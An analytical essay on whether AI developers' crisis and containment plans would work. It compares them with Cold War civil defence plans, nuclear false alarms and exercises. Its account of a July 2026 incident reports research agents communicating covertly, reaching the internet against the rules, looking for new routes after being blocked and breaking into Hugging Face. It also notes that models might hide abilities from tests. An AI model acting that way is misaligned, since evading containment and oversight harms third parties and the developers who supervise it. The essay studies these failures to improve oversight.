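GovAI also sees losses. Anthropic previously started from strong future protections and could lower them if competitors did not keep up. It now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead. A pause would have credibly signaled that the company took a danger seriously, whereas a report that admits to a high risk while defending a release will attract much less attention. Other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

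A more basic objection is that a promise to pause is useful only when pausing would hurt the company, so it loses most of its value if the company drops it when pausing would hurt too much. Competition was also the easiest pressure to foresee, and METR's 2023 proposal already had an exception for it. Anthropic did learn something new about the ambiguity of its tests, which is a good reason to revise a policy, but the existence of competitors was hardly new.

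Anthropic has since shown that it may pause without being obliged to. On 30 November, it held back the general release of new models and said it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. No incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) says that Anthropic may extend the delay in January and is moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work.

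A defender of flexibility can fairly cite this as a pause that no rule required. It also weakens the claim that pausing alone for even six weeks is ruinous, and Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. But Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By that measure, he would find a year-long pause very hard to accept, and that is roughly the kind of pause a company might need a binding promise to carry out.

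### Commitment and flexibility

Economists call the underlying problem a trade-off between commitment and flexibility. Someone saving for retirement may want to lock the money away so that they don't spend it on a holiday. But if they lock it away completely, they cannot use it to pay for an operation. As a compromise, American retirement accounts generally impose a tax penalty on early withdrawals but waive it for some large medical bills.

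A developer faces a similar choice after a worrying test result. In an invented example, a quarter of such results indicate a real danger. An unnecessary pause is worse than the right decision by 20 units, and releasing a dangerous model is worse by 100.

- Under a rigid rule, the company always pauses. It is wrong in three-quarters of cases, and its average loss is 0.75 × 20 = 15.
- With full discretion, managers can tell real dangers from false alarms, but give in to commercial pressure in 40% of the real ones. The average loss is 0.25 × 0.4 × 100 = 10.
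- Under a rule with a costly exception, managers may override the pause if they publish their reasons. They now give in to only 10% of the real dangers, but they also pause for 20% of the false alarms to avoid the embarrassment. The average loss is 0.25 × 0.1 × 100 + 0.75 × 0.2 × 20 = 5.5.

Discretion beats the rigid rule here unless managers give in more than 60% of the time. If half of the results indicated a real danger, that threshold would fall to 20%. Allowing exceptions with published reasons does best, but only if publishing reasons changes behaviour. If managers still gave in on more than 28% of the real dangers, the company would do better with full discretion and no requirement to publish reasons.

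The example also assumes that managers know more when they decide than when they wrote the rule. If they do not, discretion only gives them the chance to give in. Anthropic's complaint that its tests remain ambiguous therefore counts partly against its own conclusion. If staff cannot tell whether a model is dangerous even after testing it, they have little new information to help them improve on the original rule.

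### Commitments that can survive revision

A developer that may change its plan can still promise to change it openly. Anthropic has retained several promises of this kind. It must either follow the protections in its Risk Reports or report any noteworthy departure, and it must disclose any roadmap goals it misses. The board must approve changes to the policy, and the company must publish each new version with a list of changes. About once a year, an outside organisation checks whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, though not whether its decisions were good.

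A duty to publish reasons does not depend on a list of capabilities, so it would still apply if a model did something nobody had foreseen. It would not help much during an emergency, because Anthropic may report a departure from its commitments months later. Its main effect is on managers who know beforehand that they will have to defend their decision in public.

The current duty is fairly weak. Anthropic may publish a new policy on the day it takes effect, so critics can have no time to object. Requiring advance notice of any change that weakens a protection would have prevented a late amendment like the one before the release of Claude Opus 4. GovAI notes that the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its reports. It suggests further promises that would be relatively easy to keep, such as minimum staffing for safety goals and board approval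 before the release of any model above a certain level of ability.

A developer can also commit to a short delay that applies whatever the tests find. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait between training any model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models. The wait begins even if nobody has identified a dangerous capability, and its length is known in advance, so managers have less reason to abandon it. Two weeks may still be too short to find an ability that nobody is looking for.

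## The view that such plans mainly reassure the public

Publishing reasons and waiting for fixed periods help only if a developer has a plan that it could carry out. Sceptics doubt that any developer has one for the most serious dangers. Lee Clarke's *Mission Improbable* (1999), a sociologist's study of plans for nuclear war, reactor meltdowns and huge oil spills, gives a theoretical basis for their doubts. Clarke argues that an organisation with no experience of an event cannot base its plan on knowledge of what works. Regulators and the public still expect a plan, so the organisation writes what Clarke calls a "fantasy document" to show that it has the danger under control.

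### Fantasy documents and working plans

The US Postal Service once had a plan for nuclear war. According to Guillén's (2001) review of Clarke's book, the plan set out the lines of command, who would replace officials who had died, and what transport would be available. When a congressional committee examined the plan in the early 1980s, members asked which survivors would be able to write letters or pay bills, and who would be left to read the letters or deposit the payments.

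A fantasy document can be as detailed as a working plan, and the people who write it may believe in it. Clarke distinguishes the two by what the planners know. An electricity company regularly repairs storm damage, so it knows roughly how many crews it needs and how long they will take. Very few companies have dealt with a reactor meltdown. Clarke found that utilities nevertheless based their plans for nuclear accidents on their plans for natural disasters. Managers stressed the similarity between the two, which made an uncertainty nobody could estimate look like an ordinary, acceptable risk.

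This is a serious challenge to capability-independent plans. The disasters that English hospitals plan for are alike, and a developer that adopts a capability-independent plan would have to show that its possible emergencies are too.

Clarke thinks these documents emerge from disputes among companies, regulators, courts, local governments and protesters, rather than simply from powerful managers trying to deceive people. One such dispute concerned the Shoreham nuclear power station on Long Island, whose owner needed an evacuation plan to get an operating licence. In 1983, Suffolk County concluded that safe evacuation was impossible and refused to take part in the planning. The station never went into commercial operation.

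Clarke's criterion is too strict when applied to whole plans, because every organisation lacks experience of an emergency the first time it happens. Clarke accepts that realistic planning has reduced the harm from several disasters. It is more useful to ask, for each step of a plan, whether anyone has done it before on anything like the required scale.

### Crisis relocation

From the mid-1970s, American officials planned to evacuate cities before a nuclear attack. In a serious enough crisis with the Soviet Union, about 145 million people, nearly two-thirds of the population, would leave some 400 likely target areas for small towns and the countryside. They would live in schools, churches and other public buildings and improvise shelters against fallout. In 1982, the Reagan administration proposed a seven-year, $4.2 billion civil defence programme based on this plan. The Federal Emergency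 Management Agency estimated that about 80% of Americans would survive a large attack if relocation worked, roughly twice as many as without it.

The estimate relied on the government having days of warning and using them. It also relied on the Soviet Union not attacking while the roads were full, and not aiming at the places where people had gathered. Bus drivers, nurses and police officers would have to stay at their posts instead of looking after their own families. Small towns would have to take in and feed crowds of strangers, sometimes several times their own population.

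The first assumption alone could change the result greatly. If 80% of people survive when relocation is complete and 40% when it has not begun, and *w* is the chance of completing it in time, the expected survival rate is 40% + 40% × *w*. A planner certain that relocation would be completed in time would expect 80% to survive, while one who put the chance at one in four would expect 50%, or fewer if an attack might catch people in their cars.

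Officials supported the plan by pointing to successful evacuations before hurricanes. But forecasters can track a hurricane for days, evacuating people does not change the storm's course, and most of the country remains intact and can send help. Clarke considers the likeness between local natural disasters and nuclear war essentially a fantasy.

Critics, many of them doctors, objected that the survival figure accounted for the blast and fallout but largely left out the hunger, infection and untreated injuries that would follow. Others feared that the Soviet Union would see an evacuation as preparation for a first strike, so carrying out the plan might start the war. Many local governments, including that of Cambridge, Massachusetts, refused to take part. Congress never provided the full budget, and the agency had abandoned crisis relocation by the mid-1980s.

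No attack ever tested the 80% survival estimate, but the plan failed in peacetime because it depended on cities that would not cooperate. The estimate also assumed that people would behave as the planners hoped. In 1955, William Strath's group had not claimed to be able to forecast how people would behave.

Britain's *Protect and Survive* booklet, which officials had intended to distribute only when an attack seemed likely, went on public sale in 1980. It told most people to stay at home, build an "inner refuge", for instance by leaning doors against an inside wall and covering them with bags of earth, and store food and water for 14 days. The historian E. P. Thompson replied in his pamphlet *Protest and Survive* that such advice made nuclear war easier to contemplate. The booklet gave every family the same advice, which was reasonable far from any explosion, since earth blocks radiation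 from fallout, but close to useless a mile away.

### Outside grades for AI developers

No AI developer has had to recover a highly capable model that had spread across other people's computers and was resisting capture. Plans for such an event are therefore open to Clarke's suspicion that they mainly reassure the public. Outside reviewers have so far rated developers' preparations for it poorly.

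The *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, reports the grades that seven experts gave to nine companies. In existential safety, which includes strategies for keeping control of very advanced AI, Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six an F. This was the weakest of the six areas, and reviewers called the companies' efforts "entirely inadequate". The previous edition (2025) gave no company more than a D in this area and found that none had a credible plan for preventing catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

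The grades are averages of personal judgments. This area also covers technical research and support for outside researchers, so a D+ is not a grade for response plans alone. The evidence ends on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI wrote its 30-minute rule or built its system for halting jobs.

The index's specific criticisms are more informative than its grades. Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. Neither had defined what would trigger a pause, who would decide disputes about it or what would end it, so the endorsements were not response plans. The index also found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of its executives. xAI had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about release.

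Four companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have put a durable alternative in place. However, the Chinese company Z.ai had some meaningful arrangements for responding to incidents but no published safety framework, so a company's documents are evidently an imperfect guide to what it can do.

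AI developers' safety frameworks are weakest on unforeseen capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in AI and other high-risk industries. The frameworks scored close to zero for identifying previously unknown risks, and their measures against loss of control were underdeveloped.

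Critics often ask developers for more numbers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks disaster is the most likely result of building superintelligence, argues in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that developers present themselves as responsible managers of risk "without showing their work". It invites those who think the chance of catastrophe is acceptably low to quantify that belief. The Future of Life Institute likewise wants measurable thresholds. Numbers make a claim easier to criticise, but crisis relocation had a number too, and it made the plan look better founded than it was. The time needed to stop a training run is a more useful figure, because staff can measure it now, whereas nobody can measure the probability of containing a model unlike any that exists.

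Digital Matters' *An AI Containment Plan Is Held to a Lower Bar* (2026) reports that Guidelight AI Standards reviewed five developers in August 2026 and found that none had published a usable account of how it would contain a model that escaped its control. The reviewers looked only at public material, and several companies said they had undisclosed measures. The finding is therefore good evidence that the public cannot judge these plans, but much weaker evidence that the plans do not exist.

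Some of the companies' planning is about public reaction. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) relays a report that executives have privately rehearsed for the political backlash after an AI catastrophe. But a company can prepare for both public anger and the technical emergency.

### What a bad plan is good for

Defenders of planning reply that a plan can be useful even if its scenario is absurd. The Postal Service could have used its list of deputies and available vehicles after an earthquake. Drafting a plan also shows people what they lack. An AI developer that tries to write down who can switch off a rented data centre at night may find that nobody has asked the owner. Eisenhower made a similar point when he said that planning matters more than plans, although this is little help to anyone who has to rely on the plan itself.

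People who have planned together may also work together better. On 11 September 2001, police helicopter crews in New York warned that the second tower of the World Trade Center was about to fall. *Foundation Stones for Disaster Readiness* describes how the warning failed to reach many firefighters who could have escaped. The police and fire departments had incompatible radios, did not regularly rehearse together and reportedly had a history of feuding. A written plan might have revealed the radio problem, but it would not have replaced the radios or ended the feud. The example therefore supports joint work more than it supports written plans, and it does not support a plan that one department writes alone and files away.

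A bad plan may also do harm. Clarke suggests that organisations with fantasy documents become less vigilant, miss chances to learn and may neglect prevention because they believe they could cope with a failure. Guillén finds the book inconsistent on this point, because elsewhere Clarke seems to assume that such documents do not affect daily work, but suspects that the harm is real. The evidence is inconclusive. For an AI developer, the danger would be greatest if managers approved a riskier training run because they had a containment plan, even though nobody had tested it.

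### Secret plans

Clarke's theory explains public plans better than secret ones. Very few people saw Britain's War Book, so it can hardly have been meant to calm the public. It might still have given its readers false confidence, but there was less reason to make it look impressive.

A developer can have good reasons to keep its response plan secret. Knowing which alarms the staff watch and how long they take to respond would help a thief trying to copy a model's weights, and might help a model working against its operators. Governments also keep such procedures secret. *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* reports that when the White House announced its voluntary framework for reviewing advanced AI systems in August 2026, the process itself was classified (Coleman, 2026).

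But a company that announces a confidential plan can reassure people without letting anyone check it. Security rarely requires keeping the whole plan secret. A developer could withhold its alarm settings and network diagrams and still publish who may order a shutdown, when staff last practised one and how long it took. It could show the withheld details to outside inspectors. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists independent verification of safety claims and enforceable containment among the gaps that regulation should fill.

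### How to recognise a working plan

An outsider can learn a good deal about a plan by asking what it assumes and whether anyone has tried its steps. The table applies both questions to crisis relocation and to OpenAI's arrangements for stopping research jobs.

| Question | Crisis relocation | OpenAI's arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone carried out the main steps? | Only in much smaller evacuations | Yes, the company stopped jobs in July and September 2026 |
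| What must go right first? | Days of warning, and an enemy that waits | Monitors notice the problem, and a person or an automatic rule orders the halt |
| Who else must cooperate? | Cities, host towns and millions of families | Nobody outside, while the model runs only on computers the company controls |
| What has the planner paid? | Part of the proposed budget | About 20% more computing power for the monitored models |

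OpenAI's arrangements do much better on these questions, but only for a fairly easy task. If a copy of the model had left the company, the answers in the right-hand column would start to look like those in the middle one. A plan that works in the first hour of an emergency can therefore be a fantasy document by the second week.

Copied text is a warning sign that a plan may mainly serve to reassure the public. BP's plan for oil spills in the Gulf of Mexico, in force when its well blew out in 2010, listed walruses among the wildlife at risk, although none live there. *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, from Clarke's publisher, the University of Chicago Press, presented that spill as a case of his book's predictions coming true. An AI developer's plan might similarly promise to "restore from backup" or "patch the vulnerability". These are sensible responses to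 an ordinary break-in, but they may not be possible when the danger is something the model has learned to do.

A report written after an incident deserves the same suspicion as a plan written before one. Birkland argues in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* (2009) that many "lessons learned" reports exist mainly to prove that someone in authority has done something, and that it is difficult to test whether anyone has learned. It may be possible to test this sooner after AI incidents than after floods or earthquakes, because developers run many jobs and raise many alarms. If a company says it has fixed a slow shutdown, outsiders can ask how long the next shutdown took.

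Results that embarrass the company are the most persuasive. A developer that wants only to reassure people has little reason to reveal that its staff needed two and a half hours to stop a job, as OpenAI's did on 20 September. If a developer publishes its failed trials along with its successes, and says which emergencies it does not know how to handle, readers have better grounds to believe the rest of its plan.

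## Can a plan say when to act on a capability nobody has named?

A developer's staff may know exactly how to stop a model but not when to do it. In Cold War planning, missiles heading for the country were a very clear signal of nuclear attack. Governments spent decades building sensors to detect that one event, and the warning systems still sometimes gave false alarms.

### Three false alarms

American satellites detected the heat of rocket engines, and ground radars tracked missiles once they rose above the horizon. A missile from the Soviet Union needed about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine could arrive much sooner. Officers therefore had only a few minutes to decide whether a warning was real.

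On 9 November 1979, a training scenario got into the live computer system, and screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado, the Pentagon and the headquarters of the bomber force showed a massive Soviet attack. Fighters took off, and the aircraft from which the President would have commanded a war took off without him. Officers checked with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected no launches.

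On 3 June 1980, the bomber force's screens showed two missiles launched from submarines, and seconds later many more. Bomber crews started their engines. But the headquarters in Colorado had no sign of an attack, and the numbers on different screens did not agree. Engineers traced the false alarm to a failed computer chip that cost less than a dollar. It had put 2s into messages that should have contained zeros, and it caused another false alarm three days later.

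The Soviet Union had a similar scare on 26 September 1983. Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a warning centre when a new satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. Petrov reported a malfunction because he thought the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he did not trust the new system. Ground radars then detected nothing. The satellite system had registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket engines.

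In all three cases, people could check the alarm against evidence from a different source. A broken chip in a communications system cannot make a radar detect a missile. People also had a good idea of what an attack would look like, but this was a less reliable guide. Petrov's reasoning depended on a belief about how the Americans would begin a war, so it would have failed if a few missiles had been launched by accident or by a rogue crew.

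The early steps were also easy to undo, since crews could shut down engines and fighters could land. Warning officers needed such steps because alarms were common. In October 1980, Senators Barry Goldwater and Gary Hart reported that American officers had evaluated about 3,700 minor alarms and about 150 more serious ones in 18 months. Only a few led to a higher state of alert.

### What an AI developer lacks

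A rocket engine gives off heat no matter who built it, but a dangerous ability in an AI model has no physical signature, so staff learn about it only from what the model does. They may notice an unexpectedly high score, an unusual request to another computer, or an answer that the model should not have been able to find. Each of these often has an ordinary explanation. A high score, for example, may only mean that the training data included the answers.

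The developer can repeat a test, have another model read the records or ask an outside expert. These checks are usually less independent of one another than radar and satellites are. Rerunning a test that contains a mistake repeats the mistake, and a model that hides an ability in the first test may hide it again in the second.

The developer also lacks a complete list of dangers and cannot estimate the harm from those missing from it. William Strath's group could estimate how many people ten hydrogen bombs would kill in Britain, but an engineer who finds a model doing something inexplicable cannot tell whether the worst outcome is a wasted experiment or a national emergency. The engineer therefore cannot match the response to the danger.

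But a developer can restart a model it stopped by mistake, so it can take at least the first step on much weaker evidence than a missile warning officer can.

### Rules that do not depend on a named capability

Some current rules apply when a model's general ability increases, whatever the model turns out to be able to do. Google, for example, checks for meaningful jumps in ability during late training. OpenAI applies its Preparedness Framework to minor updates if a model's abilities rise unexpectedly, and to internal agents that can do substantially more than earlier systems. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the company's Safety Advisory Group decides. Anthropic publishes an extra risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. If it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater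 risks, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

These rules set when staff look for new dangers but give little guidance on what to look for. After a jump, OpenAI tests for the dangers it tracks, and Anthropic's extra analysis covers the dangers on its own list. A model with a new ability outside those lists could pass every test. The rules may also miss a model that improves sharply at one thing but barely at anything else.

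A plan can also put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead, as OpenAI did with Astra when it could not rule out a Critical ability. In December 2025, the company was already assuming that new models could pose a "high" risk, according to the news brief *OpenAI* (Coulton, 2025).

This rule is probably the best in the current frameworks for dangers that have been named, but it doesn't extend to unnamed ones. Nobody can rule out every unforeseen danger in any model, so a company that applied the rule consistently would have to stop all development. If the company applied it selectively, someone would have to choose the cases, and the rule includes no criteria for choosing them.

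Companies can also add to their lists. In an early version of its framework, OpenAI described a process for finding "unknown unknowns" and adding new categories of risk as they emerged. Under the current version, it reviews its categories periodically and whenever it learns something significant. The framework it wrote to comply with Californian and European law has a somewhat longer list, which includes harmful manipulation and loss of control. Most of its levels for loss of control are still exploratory. A company can extend a list over several months, but not during an emergency, when there is no time to develop the tests that a new category requires.

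The same document briefly mentions a more promising idea. When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it records its reasons, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". A response plan could use those conditions as triggers. For example, a test might be safe only because the model cannot reach the internet. If the model does reach it, staff should stop the test, even if they don't know how it happened. Staff would have to name in advance the assumptions their safety argument depends on, but not the capability itself. They could still overlook an assumption, but listing assumptions is much easier than listing everything a future model might be able to do.

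### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 incident involved hacking, a listed danger, but OpenAI had not planned for the way it happened. In April 2025, OpenAI had warned that a model able to bypass isolation or monitoring could compromise the company's ability to track every other risk. But its main safeguards applied to models in public use, and the incident happened during an internal test, mostly of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

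In August, OpenAI published a technical report that gives the dates on which people noticed something and what they did about it:

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access | In early July, the leaders of incident response still did not know about the message board or see why it mattered |
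| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual activity on the research network | Responders linked it to a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After a shared service failed, responders found that someone had taken control of it | They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the known weaknesses; tests resumed on 7 July |
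| 11–13 July | Hugging Face detected an intrusion | Hugging Face cut off the intruder |
| 19 July | At 12:03 UTC, a security tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | At 17:37, responders began to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence linking its models to the break-in | It informed Hugging Face and blocked the test completely |

OpenAI began to stop the tests on 19 July, 54 days after its own team first saw the forbidden behaviour and 22 days after the first alert from a security tool. More than five and a half hours had passed since the final alert.

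OpenAI did not end the break-in. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) puts the intruder's last action at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

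OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first public account, on 21 July, that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The account did not mention the signals from May and June. In the August report, OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some of those signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

The alert of 27 June is the most instructive. The security tool worked, and responders correctly traced the alert to a test, but they let the test continue. Signs of hacking are presumably not very surprising in a test of hacking. In 1979, officers could relax once they learned that a training exercise had caused the alarm, because an exercise contains no missiles, but in 2026 the test itself was the source of the danger. A plan should therefore require staff to show that an activity is harmless, since they may know where it came from without knowing whether it is safe.

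On 5 July, OpenAI's staff closed the routes the agents had used, as they might have after an ordinary break-in. This is often enough to stop an outside intruder, but these agents were part of OpenAI's own tests, and they looked for other routes when the tests resumed two days later. The people deciding whether to resume also lacked information that another team had gathered in May.

Rules triggered by a general jump in ability might not have helped, because the research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, and only a small number of employees used it. A rule that called for action when a safety assumption failed would have worked much better. The safety of the tests depended on keeping the agents off the open internet. On 26 May, a team saw forbidden access in a different piece of work, which was reason enough to check whether the same assumption held elsewhere.

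OpenAI is now adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour to its incident response plan, because such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. The triggers will include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and evasion of another company's security. The protocol will specify a response for each level of severity, and who may pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart. The triggers closely follow the events of July, so they may fit the next emergency less well, but they are still much more general than a list of capabilities.

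OpenAI also believes that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but staff had already received several alerts, so more would not have been enough. The 30-minute rule probably matters more, because it makes pausing the default.

Most of this timeline comes from OpenAI's own account. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at the company, but Redwood Research's *Hugging Face incident* states that they focused on 7 to 13 July and did not examine OpenAI's investigation or its planned remedies. OpenAI's dates are still fairly credible because they make its response look slower than its first account did.

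The delay also made the eventual response more disruptive. OpenAI could have stopped one test on 27 June, but by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. Staff had reported every model of that family shut down on 23 July, but found another version still running on 29 July. The company later paused some training of other models for two weeks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

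### The cryptographic weaknesses

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced findings that come closer to a capability nobody had named. While testing unreleased models in the preceding months, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. They do not affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public.

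Neither company had a threshold for the ability to find mathematical weaknesses in codes. None of Anthropic's four thresholds concerns hacking or code-breaking. Its threshold for automated research covers, in principle, any field where fast progress could threaten international security, but the company currently tests only for AI research. OpenAI's hacking thresholds concern attacks on real systems, so they arguably cover what the ability could lead to, but not the ability itself. A mathematical weakness in a code is not a flaw in a particular program, although someone who could exploit it might be able to attack many systems at once. The companies cited no framework or threshold in their statement.

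But the companies had been testing for this ability. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. The ability shown in the December findings was therefore not strictly unforeseen. Researchers had named it and could test for it, but the published frameworks contained no agreed point at which to act.

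The companies acted anyway, telling the US government about the findings and consulting it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and decided not to publish their methods. They also brought forward their move to post-quantum cryptography, from several years away to the first half of 2027. AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* (2026) reports that the companies are adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models faster. They did not announce a halt to the research, and they endorsed the argument that slowing it would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

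Much of this follows an established custom in computer security. Somebody who finds a flaw reports it privately to those who can fix it, and withholds the details until they have had time to do so. The custom works whatever the flaw is, and whether a person or a model found it. It is in effect a plan that doesn't depend on the capability, and security researchers worked it out long before these models existed. This is encouraging, but computer security may not be typical. A developer whose model found a new way to manipulate people, for example, would have no such custom to follow and no obvious office to report it to.

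The speed of this response is also harder to judge than that of the July response. The companies say they reported the weaknesses "promptly" but will not publish exact dates, so an outsider cannot tell whether this means hours or weeks. They may have good security reasons for withholding the dates.

A plan that required agreement on the severity of the harm before anyone acted would have delayed the response too long, because the severity was still unclear after the encryption flaws were discovered. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), the National Security Agency called the findings "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. On the same day, the agency and two other federal bodies issued a statement reporting no immediate and widespread threat. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI,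 Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, takes the companies' statement as a strong sign that no general collapse of encryption is imminent.

Cryptography offers better ways to check an alarm than most fields. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) explains that an attack that runs in a few hours is extremely easy to verify, because anyone with the code can see whether it works. The attack on a weaker version of HAWK could be checked this way. A subtler result, such as the one on AES, may need a computer-checked proof, and experts must still check that the proof addresses the right question.

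The case also shows that stopping a model is not always the right first step. Switching off a model does not remove a weakness it has already found, and somebody else may find the same weakness. The useful first step was to limit who could see the findings, which is easy to reverse, unlike publishing them.

### How often a general alarm would be right

A general alarm has to react to many kinds of surprise, so it will often be wrong. In an invented example, a developer produces 40 versions of its models, one of which has a dangerous ability that is on nobody's list. The alarm detects such a danger 80% of the time, but it also goes off for 10% of the harmless versions. The table gives the average result over many groups of 40.

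| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlisted danger | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| No unlisted danger | 3.9 | 35.1 | 39 |
| Total | 4.7 | 35.3 | 40 |

The chance that an alarm is real is 0.8 ÷ 4.7, or about 17%. Roughly five alarms in six are false, even though the alarm is fairly accurate, because harmless versions are much more common than dangerous ones.

A more sensitive alarm would hardly help. Even if it caught every danger, the share of alarms that were real would rise only to about 20%. Halving the false alarm rate to 5% instead would raise it to 29%. The share also depends heavily on how common unlisted dangers are, which nobody knows. If only one version in 400 had an unlisted danger, about 2% of alarms would be real.

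It can still be right to respond. With 0.8 real alarms for every 3.9 false ones, a response is worthwhile on average if the harm it prevents in a real case is at least 3.9 ÷ 0.8, or about 4.9, times the loss from a false alarm. If a false alarm wastes two days of work, the response must prevent harm equivalent to about ten days of work, and a dangerous model could easily do more harm than that. If the response is to abandon a model that took a year to build, it must prevent harm equivalent to almost five years of work. Some dangers are far worse than that, but nobody will know on the day of the alarm whether this is one of them.

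A plan can therefore specify when to take a small first step, but not when to take a drastic one. The total delay from small steps is tolerable. Four false alarms over the 40 versions would stop work for about eight days if each pause lasted two days. If each lasted two weeks, the total would be about eight weeks, and managers would soon look for reasons to ignore the alarm.

Before taking a larger step, the developer needs a second source of evidence, as the warning officers had. Suppose a second check confirms 90% of the real dangers and 20% of the false alarms. Of the original 4.7 alarms, 0.72 real ones and 0.78 false ones would remain, so the chance that a confirmed alarm was real would be 48%. The developer could then reasonably take a much larger step. But this assumes the two checks make different mistakes. If both rely on the same records of the model's reasoning, and those records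 are misleading, the second check adds little.

The first step therefore has to cause little disruption and be easy to reverse, and staff should not have to justify a false alarm afterward. The pause should last until someone has completed the second check. If it expired automatically, a dangerous model could restart just because staff were too busy to check it.

Even a well-designed alarm would miss some dangers. In the example, a version that sets off no alarm still has about a 0.6% chance of being dangerous, compared with 2.5% before the test. In one of every five groups of 40 versions, the alarm would miss the dangerous one. The developer would then have no signal to act on until the model did something visible, and another company might see it first, as Hugging Face did in July.

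## Can exercises show whether a plan would work?

No two countries have fought each other with nuclear weapons, and no developer has lost control of a model on a catastrophic scale, so planners in both fields have to rely on rehearsals. In a tabletop exercise, decision-makers talk through an invented emergency, usually in a few hours. In a drill, staff carry out some of the real steps, such as leaving a building or switching off a machine. The most useful results of Cold War exercises were often ones the organisers were not looking for.

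### Operation Alert

American civil defence officials held a national exercise called Operation Alert every year from 1954 to 1961. For the June 1955 exercise, they assumed that nuclear bombs had hit more than 50 cities and killed millions of people. Sirens sounded across the country, and President Eisenhower and about 15,000 federal employees left Washington for emergency sites.

During the exercise, Eisenhower declared simulated nationwide martial law, which was not in the script. Civil defence planners had assumed that states and cities would stay in charge with federal help, and the army had made no serious preparations to govern in their place. Eisenhower later told reporters that with so many cities in ruins and Congress scattered, he had seen no other way to take charge quickly enough.

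The planners had discovered that the President did not share one of their main assumptions. They could hardly have learned this by rereading their documents, and a stand-in would probably have followed the script. Government lawyers then had to work out what a President could legally do in such a case, and the White House told agencies to prepare the emergency orders that later filled Eisenhower's Emergency File.

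The public part of the exercise went less well. In New York, police arrested more than two dozen people who refused to take shelter. The protests grew over the following years, and the government gave up the annual public drill after 1961.

### Fallex 62

In September 1962, NATO staffs and West German ministries rehearsed a war that began with a Soviet nuclear attack on Western Europe. The exercise took place mainly in headquarters, with few troops in the field. The magazine *Der Spiegel* reported that between 10 and 15 million people died in the scenario in West Germany and Britain alone. Medical care broke down, food supplies failed and the authorities lost control of the refugees on the roads. According to the magazine, NATO gave the West German armed forces the lowest of its four grades, "conditionally ready for defence".

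The government immediately pursued the journalists. In October, police occupied the magazine's offices and arrested its publisher, Rudolf Augstein, and several colleagues on suspicion of treason. The defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, lost his post after misleading parliament about his part in the affair. In 1965 a federal court refused to put Augstein on trial.

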